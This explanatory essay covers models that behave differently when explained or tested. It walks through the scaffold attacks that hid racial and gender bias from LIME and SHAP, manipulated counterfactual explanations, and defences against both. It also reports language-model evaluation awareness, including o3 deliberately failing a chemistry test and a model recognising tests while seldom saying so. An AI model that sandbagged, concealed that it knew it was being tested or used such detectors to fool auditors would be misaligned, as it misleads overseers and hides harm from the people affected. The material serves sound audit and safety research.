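# Models that behave differently when explained or tested: from fooling LIME and SHAP to evaluation awareness

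## Explanations, tests and systems that can recognise them

Some machine-learning models behave one way in ordinary use and another way when someone examines them. The examiner may be a bank supervisor asking why a model refused a loan, or a laboratory running safety tests on a chatbot before its release. Both send the model inputs and use its outputs to draw conclusions about how it behaves in deployment, meaning real use. Those conclusions can be wrong if the model responds to signs that an input comes from an examiner. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deliberately built such a model. It judged criminal defendants by race alone, and LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, mostly failed to show this. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now raise the same problem, although nobody designed them to. They often recognise safety tests,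 and some act differently when they do.

### Why outsiders examine models

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process. Its purposes include checking legal compliance and verifying a maker's claims about its product. The auditor examines the auditee's model. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for bias before their first use and every year after that.

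In Austria, a mobile phone operator turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer had a right to an explanation that would allow them to understand and challenge the decision. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, gives people a similar right to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions by certain high-risk systems that significantly affect them. The Act's obligations for this group of systems now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

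Financial supervisors have a further reason to want explanations, because a model that nobody understands may underprice risks or discriminate unlawfully for a long time before anyone notices. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, says that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that cannot be understood.

Outside examination of the most capable language models depends largely on developers' goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its American counterpart has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, and has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*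 (2026).

### Black-box and white-box access

How much an auditor can learn depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define white-box access as full access to the system. The auditor can inspect its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), and can train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between. Casper and colleagues add outside-the-box access, which means access to documentation, training data and other information about how the developer made the model.

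Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. They argue that the law should guarantee auditors at least black-box access, because it protects trade secrets and allows one standard procedure to be used for many different models. They also say that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", whereas human recruiters can misreport whom they would hire when audited.

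The guarantee holds only in a narrow sense. A fixed model gives the same answer, or the same spread of answers, to the same input, whoever sends it. But an auditor has to infer from the queries how the model would answer inputs that nobody has sent yet. That inference works only if the queries resemble real use in every respect that affects the model's answers, and a list of inputs and outputs cannot establish this by itself. Casper and colleagues make the general point that no finite number of queries yields a guarantee about a black box without further assumptions. Cen and Alur list resistance to manipulation among the limits of their framework.

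### LIME

A post hoc explanation is an account of why a trained model gave an output, produced by a separate method. Readers can follow the branches of a small decision tree without one, but they need one for a neural network with millions of weights. LIME and SHAP are two methods often used to produce these explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite international guidance under which insurers could make the use of a complex model conditional on such tools, and a British survey in which SHAP was among the techniques financial firms used most.

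Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Suppose a model has predicted flu from a patient's record. LIME makes many copies of the record, leaves out some of the symptoms in each, and sends these artificial inputs, called explainer queries, to the model. It records each prediction, gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the weighted results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In this example, they show that sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For a text, LIME deletes words, and for a photograph, it greys out patches. For a table of numbers, in the set-up that Slack and colleagues used, it adds random noise to every value.

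In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]².

Here f is the model being examined and x is the input whose prediction needs explaining. The sum runs over the explainer queries z, and z′ is the simplified version of a query that g takes as input, such as a list of which words are present. The function πₓ(z) measures how close z is to x. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is a user-chosen width, so distant queries get little weight. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. In their experiments it rules out any explanation with more than K features, and K can be as small as a reader needs.

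LIME can reveal faults that accuracy figures do not show, provided the model was not built to fool it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94 per cent of unseen messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to that collection, which would not help it classify messages from elsewhere.

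### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share one form: each gives every feature a number, and the numbers add up to approximately the model's output. They then asked which numbers are the right ones. Their answer comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the features of an input and the payout is the model's prediction. The value for feature i is

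φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that output from learning feature i once S is known. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the features could be learned. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within this family of methods, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the credits given to the features add up exactly to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model is changed to depend on it more.

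Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so computing v(S) requires filling in the missing values. Ideally, one would average the model's output over people who share the known values. In practice, SHAP usually takes the missing values from a background data set regardless of the known ones, which treats the features as independent. The resulting queries combine part of a real applicant's record with part of a background record, so a query may pair a 19-year-old's age with thirty years of employment.

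In an invented example of the arithmetic, a lender's model predicts the risk of default from two features, whether the applicant belongs to a minority group and how long they have been in their current job. The applicant belongs to the minority and started their job recently. The background data consist of one record, for a member of the majority who has been in their job for a long time.

| Query | Group | Time in job | Model's answer |
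|---|---|---|---|
| Background record | majority | long | 0.2 |
| Hybrid | minority | long | 0.6 |
| Hybrid | majority | short | 0.3 |
| Applicant | minority | short | 0.9 |

With two features, each of the two differences in the formula has weight ½. The value for group is ½(0.6 − 0.2) + ½(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. The value for time in the job is ½(0.3 − 0.2) + ½(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.2. They add up to 0.7, the difference between the background answer of 0.2 and the applicant's 0.9. The explanation is damning and correct, because group membership accounts for most of this applicant's extra risk score.

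The number of subsets doubles with every feature, so twenty features give more than a million. Kernel SHAP avoids computing them one by one. It minimises the same expression as LIME, L + Ω, but sets Ω to zero and weights the queries differently. A query in which k of M features keep the applicant's values has weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The background record and the applicant get infinite weight, which forces the explanation to match the model at both. In the lender's case, each hybrid gets a weight of ½, and Kernel SHAP minimises ½(0.4 − φ_group)² + ½(0.1 − φ_job)² with the two values adding up to 0.7. The solution is again φ_group = 0.5 and φ_job = 0.2.

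### A rule in two parts

Of the four answers in the lender's table, two concern hybrids. Someone who controls the answers to the hybrids can change the explanation and leave the decision on the real applicant alone. Slack and colleagues wrote this down as a general recipe:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real input, and ψ(x) if it looks like an inspection.

Here f is the biased rule the auditee wants to use, ψ is a harmless rule for show, and e is the scaffolded classifier that combines them. Slack and colleagues assume that the auditee must give customers and regulators black-box access and expects them to reject f if they discover its bias.

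If the lender's ψ depends only on time in the job, with 0.2 for long and 0.9 for short, the hybrid from the minority with a long time in the job gets 0.2 instead of 0.6. The other hybrid gets 0.9 instead of 0.3. The value for group becomes ½(0.2 − 0.2) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0, and the value for time in the job becomes 0.7. The applicant's score is still 0.9, but the explanation now attributes the whole increase to the short time in the job.

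With only two columns, the trick would be hard to sustain, because genuine applicants will also have these combinations and e would have to apply the harmless rule to them too. In a table with dozens of columns, a hybrid often resembles no real applicant. It is an off-distribution input, one unlike those the model receives in real use, and a second classifier can learn to detect it.

LIME's built-in check can miss a wrong explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the model's answers and showing the user the result, but they measure the fit on the explainer queries. If ψ is a simple rule and answers nearly all of those queries, the fit can be excellent even though the explanation describes the wrong rule.

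### Recognition, conduct and origin

The same formula fits a language model that behaves well in tests and worse outside them, although nobody writes a separate f and ψ for it. One network produces every answer, and its grounds for treating something as a test may be stronger or weaker. The formula therefore describes the model's behaviour rather than its code. It also combines claims that need separate evidence.

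A scaffolded classifier's ability to recognise an inspection depends on how accurately its detector separates inspection queries from real records. In a language model, the ability to tell that a conversation or task is a test is called evaluation awareness.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. A model can also behave differently in tests and in use without recognising anything, simply because the test tasks are shorter or the tools work differently. A difference in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of recognition. To connect the two, researchers have to hold the task constant and change either the signs of a test or the model's recognition of them.

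If an auditee built the behaviour in deliberately, it had a motive and may have left traces in source code or documents, which outside-the-box access would help to find. If the behaviour arose in training, the developer may not know about it and the tests may mislead the developer too, so honest disclosure helps much less.

### Tests of language models

Laboratories run two broad kinds of test on a language model before release. Capability tests measure what it can do, such as find and exploit software weaknesses or answer questions about making biological agents. Conduct tests, which specialists usually call propensity evaluations, measure what it tends to do, such as deceive its users, flatter them or resist being shut down. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, notes that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment decisions to thresholds that such tests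 inform.

A model that responds to being tested would look better than it is on a conduct test and weaker than it is on a test of dangerous capabilities. Deliberately scoring below one's ability is called sandbagging. O'Brien describes a case from 2025 in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test, with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. Because the note spelled out the stakes, the case shows that a model can sandbag when given a reason to, but not how often a model would infer such a reason unaided.

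The researchers could see the correct answers because many current models write out intermediate steps before they reply. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the most direct place to look for evaluation awareness. A statement there such as "this is probably a test" counts as verbalised awareness, but the absence of one is little evidence that the model is unaware. O'Brien reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, identified evaluations correctly 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Casper and colleagues add that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they made those decisions.

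White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's activations as well as its text. A linear probe is a classifier that uses these activations to detect a property, such as whether the input is a test. It multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train it on examples whose answer they know. A successful probe shows that the information is present inside the model, which is relevant to whether the model recognises tests, but the model may not use it.

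The usual measure of a probe or any other detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a detector of tests scores two tests at 0.9 and 0.4 and two real conversations at 0.6 and 0.1, the test scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so an auditor cannot work out from it how many false alarms to expect in practice.

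In steering, researchers find a direction in a model's activations that is associated with a concept, then add or remove some of it while the model runs. To find a "test" direction, they often subtract the model's average activations on ordinary conversations from its average activations on tests. If the model behaves worse when they weaken this direction, that is evidence that recognising tests was affecting its behaviour. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the direction isolates test recognition, and strong steering can also disturb unrelated abilities.

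## The 2020 scaffolded classifier that hid racial bias from LIME and SHAP

For each of three public data sets, Slack and colleagues built a biased rule f, a harmless rule ψ and a detector to choose between them. They then measured how often LIME and SHAP still ranked race or gender as the most important feature when that feature alone determined the decisions.

### What the auditee needs

In this scenario, the auditee wants to use f to make decisions about parole, bail or credit, and it has a sample of the records f will run on. The scaffold surrounds f without changing it, so f can be any classifier. The auditee doesn't have to tamper with the explanation software, but it must know which explanation method the auditor will use, because it trains the detector on imitations of that method's queries.

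Slack and colleagues checked that explainer queries can be told apart from real records by making LIME-style queries from the COMPAS records described below and mixing them with the originals. They reduced the mixture to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible. The queries were distributed very differently from the real records even in two dimensions, and a classifier that uses all the columns has much more information for telling them apart.

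### The data and the three parts

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The COMPAS data set, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51.4 per cent are African-American. It records their criminal history, time in jail and prison, demographic details and risk scores. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities and labels each by whether violent crime there is above the median. Its sensitive feature is the white share of the population, which ranges from 2.68 to 99.63 per cent. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants and labels each as a good or bad customer. Its sensitive feature is gender, and 69 per cent of the applicants are men.

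The biased rule f based its predictions only on race or gender. For COMPAS, it predicted 1 for every African-American defendant and 0 for everyone else. It also used race for Communities and Crime, and it used gender for German Credit.

For ψ, Slack and colleagues added an artificial column, uncorrelated with race, to the COMPAS and Communities and Crime data. ψ predicted 1 if the column held a 1, and 0 otherwise. The column was a decoy, a feature the auditee wants the explanation to point to. A second version of ψ used two decoy columns and predicted 1 when exactly one of them held a 1. For German Credit, they added no columns and had ψ use an existing one, loan payments as a percentage of income.

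The detector was a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, here 100. To train it, Slack and colleagues altered each real record as the explanation method would, adding noise for LIME and substituting background values for SHAP. The background values came from the centres of ten clusters of similar records. They labelled the originals as real and the altered copies as queries, except for copies that happened to match a real record. They built everything on 90 per cent of the data and tested it on the other 10 per cent, using the standard LIME and Kernel SHAP software.

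### How well it hid the bias

Both methods correctly ranked the sensitive feature first when applied to f without a scaffold. The table shows the share of test records on which the scaffold moved that feature out of first place, and how often the scaffolded classifier e made the same prediction as f on real records.

| Data set | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with f, scaffold for LIME | Agreement with f, scaffold for SHAP |
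|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 100% | 80% |

The attack hid the sensitive feature from LIME almost completely. The feature ranked second or third about as often as any irrelevant column. When ψ used two decoys, they took the first two places for nearly all records. In Slack and colleagues' example of one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the decoy 0 before the attack. Afterwards, it gave race 0 and the decoy 0.42. The other features averaged 0 both times.

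With the LIME scaffold, the auditee also gave up no discrimination on the test set, since e agreed with f on every real record. The SHAP scaffold changed some decisions. Each disagreement means that the detector misclassified a real record as a query, so ψ answered instead of f. There were more such errors than disagreements, because ψ sometimes gives the same answer as f by chance. If ψ matches f half the time, the 25 per cent disagreement rate in Communities and Crime means that the detector misclassified about half the real communities, and the 9 per cent rate in COMPAS means about 18 per cent of the defendants. The data set with the most complete concealment from SHAP was thus also the one where the auditee gave up the most discrimination. A detector that classifies many inputs as queries hides f well, but it also keeps f from making many of the real decisions.

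### How accurate the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and recorded how often race came first in the explanations. They measured each detector by its F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are queries) and recall (the share of queries that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1.

With a poor detector, both methods showed that the classifier used race. LIME failed later than SHAP but more abruptly, becoming very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP began to go wrong at a score of about 0.45 but deteriorated slowly, and only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and got nearly identical curves, with LIME failing sharply above 0.75 and SHAP declining gradually from about 0.5. It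 mostly reran the original code, so it shows that the finding is reproducible but does not test whether it holds in other settings. F1 also depends on the proportion of queries in the test set, so an auditor could not apply these thresholds to another experiment.

LIME probably failed abruptly because the coefficients for race and the decoy swap ranks at about the same point for every defendant. LIME fits a regression to all the queries, and f answers some of them while ψ answers the rest. If the detector misses queries at random, the coefficient for race shrinks in proportion to the share the detector catches, and the decoy's coefficient grows by the same proportion. They swap ranks when the detector catches half the queries. If it does so with no false alarms, its F1 score is 0.67, a little below the range in which LIME failed.

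### Why SHAP resisted more

Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP being harder to fool to local accuracy, the requirement that the credits it assigns to features add up to the prediction. This requirement tends to spread credit over several features when no single one is the most informative.

An idealised calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how the spreading works. Suppose that the detector recognises every composite input, meaning every input that contains any background values, and that only the untouched record x gets f's answer. In every order in which the features could be revealed, ψ supplies the answers until the last feature is in place. At that moment the answer becomes f(x), where ψ would have given ψ(x). The feature that comes last therefore receives the extra amount f(x) − ψ(x). Each of the M features comes last in one Mth of the orders, and the Shapley value averages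 over all of them, so

φᵢ = φᵢ(ψ) + [f(x) − ψ(x)] / M,

where φᵢ(ψ) is the value that feature i would have if ψ gave all the answers.

If f and ψ agree about x, the second term is zero and nothing of f shows. This was the case with the lender in the previous section, because both rules gave the applicant a score of 0.9. Now take an African-American defendant whose decoy column holds a 0. The biased rule gives 1 and the harmless rule gives 0, so the gap is 1. Let the only background record belong to a white defendant with a 1 in the decoy column, for whom ψ gives 1. Under ψ alone, race would have the value 0 and the decoy −1. The formula then gives:

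| Feature | M = 2 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 + 1/2 = 0.5 | 0 + 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Decoy | −1 + 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 + 1/10 = −0.9 |
| Each of the other features | – | 0 + 1/10 = 0.1 |

Both columns add up to 0, the difference SHAP must account for between f's answer of 1 for the defendant and ψ's answer of 1 for the background record. With two features, race counts for as much as the decoy, and an auditor could hardly overlook it. With ten, race no longer stands out because it has the same small value as eight columns that neither rule uses. LIME offers even less protection, because its regression does not have to match the model's answer on the real record.

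Real detectors also miss some composites, and they are most likely to miss those that differ from a real record in only one column. Kernel SHAP gives these composites great weight. With ten features, each has a weight of 0.1, seventy times the weight of a composite with half its columns replaced. Suppose that the detector in the example misses all the composites with one replaced column and catches the rest. The biased rule then classifies the missed composites, and its output changes only when the replaced column is race. The SHAP value for race rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and the value for each irrelevant column falls to 0.08. An auditor who compared race with the other columns would have reason to look further.

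The same arithmetic may explain why two decoys worked less well than one against SHAP. Two decoys split the credit that a single decoy would get. If they split it equally in the ten-feature example, each has a value of −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 instead of −0.9, so fewer missed composites are enough to move race into first place.

### Other settings and other methods

Changing the settings of the explanation method did not stop the attack when Slack and colleagues tried it on COMPAS. For LIME, they changed the distance measure and varied the width, which controls how quickly LIME discounts distant queries, from about a fifth of its default value to somewhat above the default. The attack worked equally well each time, because these settings change how much each query counts but the queries still go to ψ. For SHAP, they had trained the detector on a background of ten clusters, and it worked as well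 when SHAP used five or fifteen. The attack hid the bias even better when the background was all zeros.

Scaffolds built against LIME, however, had no effect on SHAP's explanations, and those built against SHAP had only varying success against LIME. This is probably because the two methods' queries look different. A detector trained on LIME's queries learns to recognise noise in every column, but SHAP's composites contain no noise. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, likewise found SHAP easier to defend because its queries are more realistic.

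An auditor who ran both LIME and SHAP would therefore have exposed the scaffolds built to fool LIME in the 2020 experiment. Running both helps only if the auditee has prepared for just one, and the auditee is free to prepare for both.

### From toy rules to trained models

The rules in the 2020 experiment were unrealistically simple. No lender or court would want an f that ignores everything except race, and an auditor with real records could catch one without any explanation method by counting the predictions by race, since every African-American defendant gets a 1 and nobody else does. The experiment proves that LIME and SHAP can miss an extreme bias, but not that the bias would go undetected in an audit that also compares outcomes. It did not test a model that mixes a moderate bias with legitimate grounds, where explanations matter most because a difference in outcomes could have an innocent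 cause.

The artificial decoys were also unrealistic, because a bank would struggle to explain why all its decisions seem to depend on a meaningless column. German Credit is a better test because ψ used a column that any lender might plausibly rely on. The attack still moved gender out of first place in 91 per cent of LIME's explanations and 85 per cent of SHAP's.

In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) replaced the toy rules with trained models. Their four computer security data sets cover phishing websites, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops, and range from 1,140 to almost 236,000 rows. In each, they chose a feature to hide, such as whether a website uses an encrypted connection or a network session included failed logins. They trained f with this feature and ψ without it, using logistic regression, boosted decision trees and two small neural networks.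 They also trained one detector on the queries of both LIME and SHAP, so an auditor no longer gains an advantage by running the two together.

They report that the attack worked for every data set and every type of model, but they show the explanations for only one combination, a neural network on the online shops, the smallest data set. LIME always ranked the hidden feature third for the biased model but did not place it in the top five for the scaffolded model. SHAP ranked the feature first for more than 60 per cent of the shops before the attack and lower afterwards.

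The scaffolded models were also almost as accurate as the originals, but their accuracy leaves it unclear how much of f's reliance on the hidden feature the auditee would keep. Since ψ was itself a competent model trained on the same task, e would stay accurate even if the detector sent many real records to ψ. Slack and colleagues measured how often e agreed with f, which shows directly whether the hidden behaviour survives in use.

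In *Deceiving Post-hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection*, Senevirathna, Siniarski and colleagues describe a commercial motive for such an attack. Someone could plant a scaffold in a system that screens network traffic, so that the system obstructs a competitor's service and favours affiliated ones. In their demonstration, the explanations credited an unrelated feature with influence that came from the feature recording the type of service.

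These demonstrations use far more data than the 2020 experiment, but all of it is still in tables. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists only one other attack on explanations that puts a substitute model in front of a biased one, and it was also tested on credit records. Tables suit the scaffold because each column has a limited range of plausible values and LIME and SHAP alter those values in predictable ways. The demonstrations don't show how well a scaffold would work on photographs or text. They also don't show how vulnerable explanations that use a network's gradients are, a question Slack and colleagues left to later research.

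An attacker can also fool LIME without a separate detector. Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, hid decisive features by altering the model itself, exploiting the gap between its numerical scores and the final decisions based on them. When Mia and Pritom tried this attack on the intrusion data, the average importance of failed logins fell from 0.35 to 0.14, moving the feature from first place to third. The model's F1 score on its task also fell, from 82 to 77 per cent.

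### Counterfactual explanations

LIME and SHAP identify which features counted against a rejected applicant. A counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would have led the model to approve the application, such as a slightly smaller loan. These changes are called recourse, and their cost is the distance between the applicant's record and the changed one. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that the party being audited can manipulate these explanations too, without detecting any queries.

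Many methods find the changed record x′ by minimising

G(x, x′) = λ · (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's probability of a favourable decision. The first term draws the search towards records that the model approves, the second keeps it close to the applicant, and λ sets the balance between them. The search usually starts at x and moves in small steps that each lower G. If G has several local minima, the starting point determines which one the search reaches, even if another is lower.

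An auditor can use such a method to test for discrimination. Rejected people in a protected group, such as women, should need about as large a change to be accepted, on average, as everyone else who was rejected. An auditee that wants to pass this test and still give men an easier route to acceptance can train the model together with a small change δ to the records. Searches that start from men's unaltered records end in distant local minima, so men seem to need changes as large as women do. Searches that start from x + δ end in a nearby minimum, which gives men a smaller change to make. In an example with German Credit, δ changed a man's age by half a year.

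The auditee trains the model in two stages. In the first, it looks for a small δ that gets rejected men approved when added to their records, while keeping the model accurate. In the second, it fixes δ and adjusts the model so that the changes the search says people need for approval are equally large for both groups on unaltered records, but small for men once δ is added. This requires calculating how the search's result changes with the model's weights. Slack and colleagues derived a formula for this that does not depend on how the search is programmed, so the same procedure works for many explanation methods.

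They trained neural networks on two of their earlier data sets and attacked four search methods. In Communities and Crime, the protected group was communities with a black majority, and the favourable outcome was a low-crime prediction. With the best-known method, by Wachter and colleagues, recourse required an average change of 35.68 for the protected communities and 35.31 for the others, so the model looked fair. After the auditee added δ, the change required for the other communities fell 20-fold, to 1.76. With the other three methods, it fell between 2.3-fold and 4.5-fold. In German Credit, where the search could change only 7 features instead of 99, the reductions were about twofold for all four methods.

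The manipulation lowered accuracy on Communities and Crime from 81.2 per cent for an ordinary network to between 77.9 and 81.1 per cent for the manipulated ones. A strict auditor might also notice that with DiCE, another of the four methods, the recourse cost was higher for the protected communities (49.62) than for the others (42.63) even without δ.

The scaffold behaves well only when it detects signs of inspection, whereas the manipulated network in this attack treats every unaltered record fairly, and the auditee adds a secret signal, δ, to the records of people it wants to favour. An auditor who tests only the network with ordinary records never encounters δ, but one who collects the advice given to real customers would see that men and women were told to make changes of different sizes, because the auditee has to add δ in its live service to benefit from the scheme. *Feature Attributions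 and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by the same researchers, puts both attacks into one scenario, in which a model's owner knows what the auditor will check. With LIME, the auditor checks whether the sensitive feature ranks high, and with counterfactuals, whether both groups must make equally large changes to get a favourable outcome.

Slack and colleagues also tested defences on Communities and Crime. The most effective was to start the search from a randomly shifted copy of the record. Even a network trained to overcome this defence could cut the cost only 1.2-fold, and its accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent. Limiting the search to fewer features weakened the attack with little effect on accuracy. Using a network with a quarter of the parameters also weakened it, but accuracy dropped from 80 to 72 per cent.

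All these attacks assume that the party being audited knows the auditor's method in advance. An auditor could keep it secret, but Slack and colleagues point out that public bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency often publish their tests for transparency. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a model trained to deceive one counterfactual method would also deceive another.

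## Explainer queries that look like real data, and ways to detect a scaffold

A scaffold depends on distinguishing explainer queries from real records, so an auditor can defeat it by making the queries look real. The auditor can also keep the standard queries and look for inconsistencies between the model's answers to them and its answers on real records, because a scaffolded model follows a different rule for each.

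### Generating realistic records

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, gave LIME and SHAP more realistic queries. They made the queries with data generators, models that learn the patterns in real records and produce new records with similar patterns. The title refers to diesel cars whose software cut emissions only during official tests.

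For example, in a table of house sizes and prices, SHAP's usual background records produce large houses at very low prices. A generator that has learned that large houses cost more fills in a plausible price instead.

They tried three generators. The first is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and rebuilds it with small random variations. The second describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters and draws new records from them. The third builds a forest of random decision trees. To make a record, it follows a path down one tree, gives each feature tested along the way a value that fits the path, and fills in the remaining features from the real records that end at the same leaf.

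For LIME, the generated records replaced the noisy copies altogether. For SHAP, they replaced only the background records, so each query still combined part of a real record with part of a generated one.

An attacker can use generators too, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested each one against a scaffold whose detector was trained on that generator's output, and against scaffolds prepared for other queries.

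### IME

They also tested IME, an older method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Like SHAP, it estimates Shapley values, but it does so by plain sampling instead of fitting a linear model. To find the value of feature i, IME picks a random order of the features and a random record w from the training data. It then builds two composites. Both take the applicant's values for the features that come before i in the order and w's values for those that come after. One composite has the applicant's value for i and the other has w's. The difference between the model's two answers is one sample, and IME averages m of them:

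φ̂ᵢ = (1/m) · Σ [ f(composite with the applicant's i) − f(composite with w's i) ].

This takes many queries. For a random forest trained on COMPAS, IME needed about 45,000 samples. The tree-based generator reduced this to about 27,000, with a slightly larger error.

IME's composites are probably harder to detect than SHAP's because both halves come from real people. SHAP takes its background values from cluster centres, which may not be plausible records.

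### Results against a prepared attacker

The table shows how often each method correctly ranked the sensitive feature first when the attacker had trained its detector on the same kind of queries the auditor used.

| Data set | LIME | LIME with trees | SHAP | SHAP with trees | IME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one decoy | 0% | 100% | 43% | 20% | 77% |
| COMPAS, two decoys | 10% | 100% | 33% | 50% | 94% |
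| German Credit | 0% | 92% | 10% | 0% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime, one decoy | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Communities and Crime, two decoys | 0% | 0% | 21% | 4% | 57% |

The tree-based generator greatly improved LIME's results on COMPAS and German Credit. IME did well on the same data without any generator. SHAP mostly did worse with the generator than without it, at least by this measure. SHAP's composites can still look unrealistic when the generated values do not fit the real ones.

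The trees did not help on the Communities and Crime dataset. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think this is because the dataset's features constrain one another. For instance, several columns give the shares of different ethnic groups in a community, which must add up to 100%. A generator is unlikely to reproduce all such constraints exactly, and a detector can learn to flag records that break them.

The other generators were less reliable. LIME with the cluster-based generator ranked race first for every COMPAS defendant when the attacker had prepared for ordinary LIME, but for none when the attacker had the same generator and used one decoy. A defence that works only against an unprepared attacker may succeed more because its queries are unexpected than because they are realistic. Ordinary LIME also exposed nearly every scaffold whose detector had trained on the neural network's records, ranking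 the sensitive feature first at least 98 per cent of the time on all three data sets.

Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, had earlier tried a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial records and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. When the attacker had the same generator, LIME ranked the sensitive feature first in 82.7 per cent of explanations for COMPAS, 16.8 per cent for German Credit and 0.6 per cent for Communities and Crime.

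Discarding the queries that the discriminator classified as unrealistic raised these figures to 84.3, 28.8 and 6.2 per cent. The last figure understates the improvement, because the white share of the population was among the ten most important of the 100 features in 83 per cent of explanations with the filter, compared with 11 per cent without it. An auditor who looks beyond the top-ranked feature could therefore notice it even on this data set.

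Chauhan and colleagues' method, SHLIME, keeps the standard queries and multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, its accuracy stayed above 80 per cent until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then fell more gradually than LIME's. However, the scaffolds in this test targeted either LIME or SHAP, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need an attacker built against the combination. Such an attacker would probably succeed, because Mia and Pritom had already trained a single detector on the queries of both methods, and a scaffold that makes both values for race close to zero also makes their product close to zero.

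### An attacker that waits until it is sure

In these experiments, the scaffold used f whenever its detector considered an input more likely to be real than not. A more cautious attacker can demand stronger evidence. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja modelled this with a threshold t:

e(x) = f(x) if p(x) ≥ t, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where p(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that x is a real record. With a higher t, fewer queries reach the biased rule, but so do fewer real people. The table gives the results for COMPAS with one decoy. Again, the attacker trained its detector on the auditor's kind of queries.

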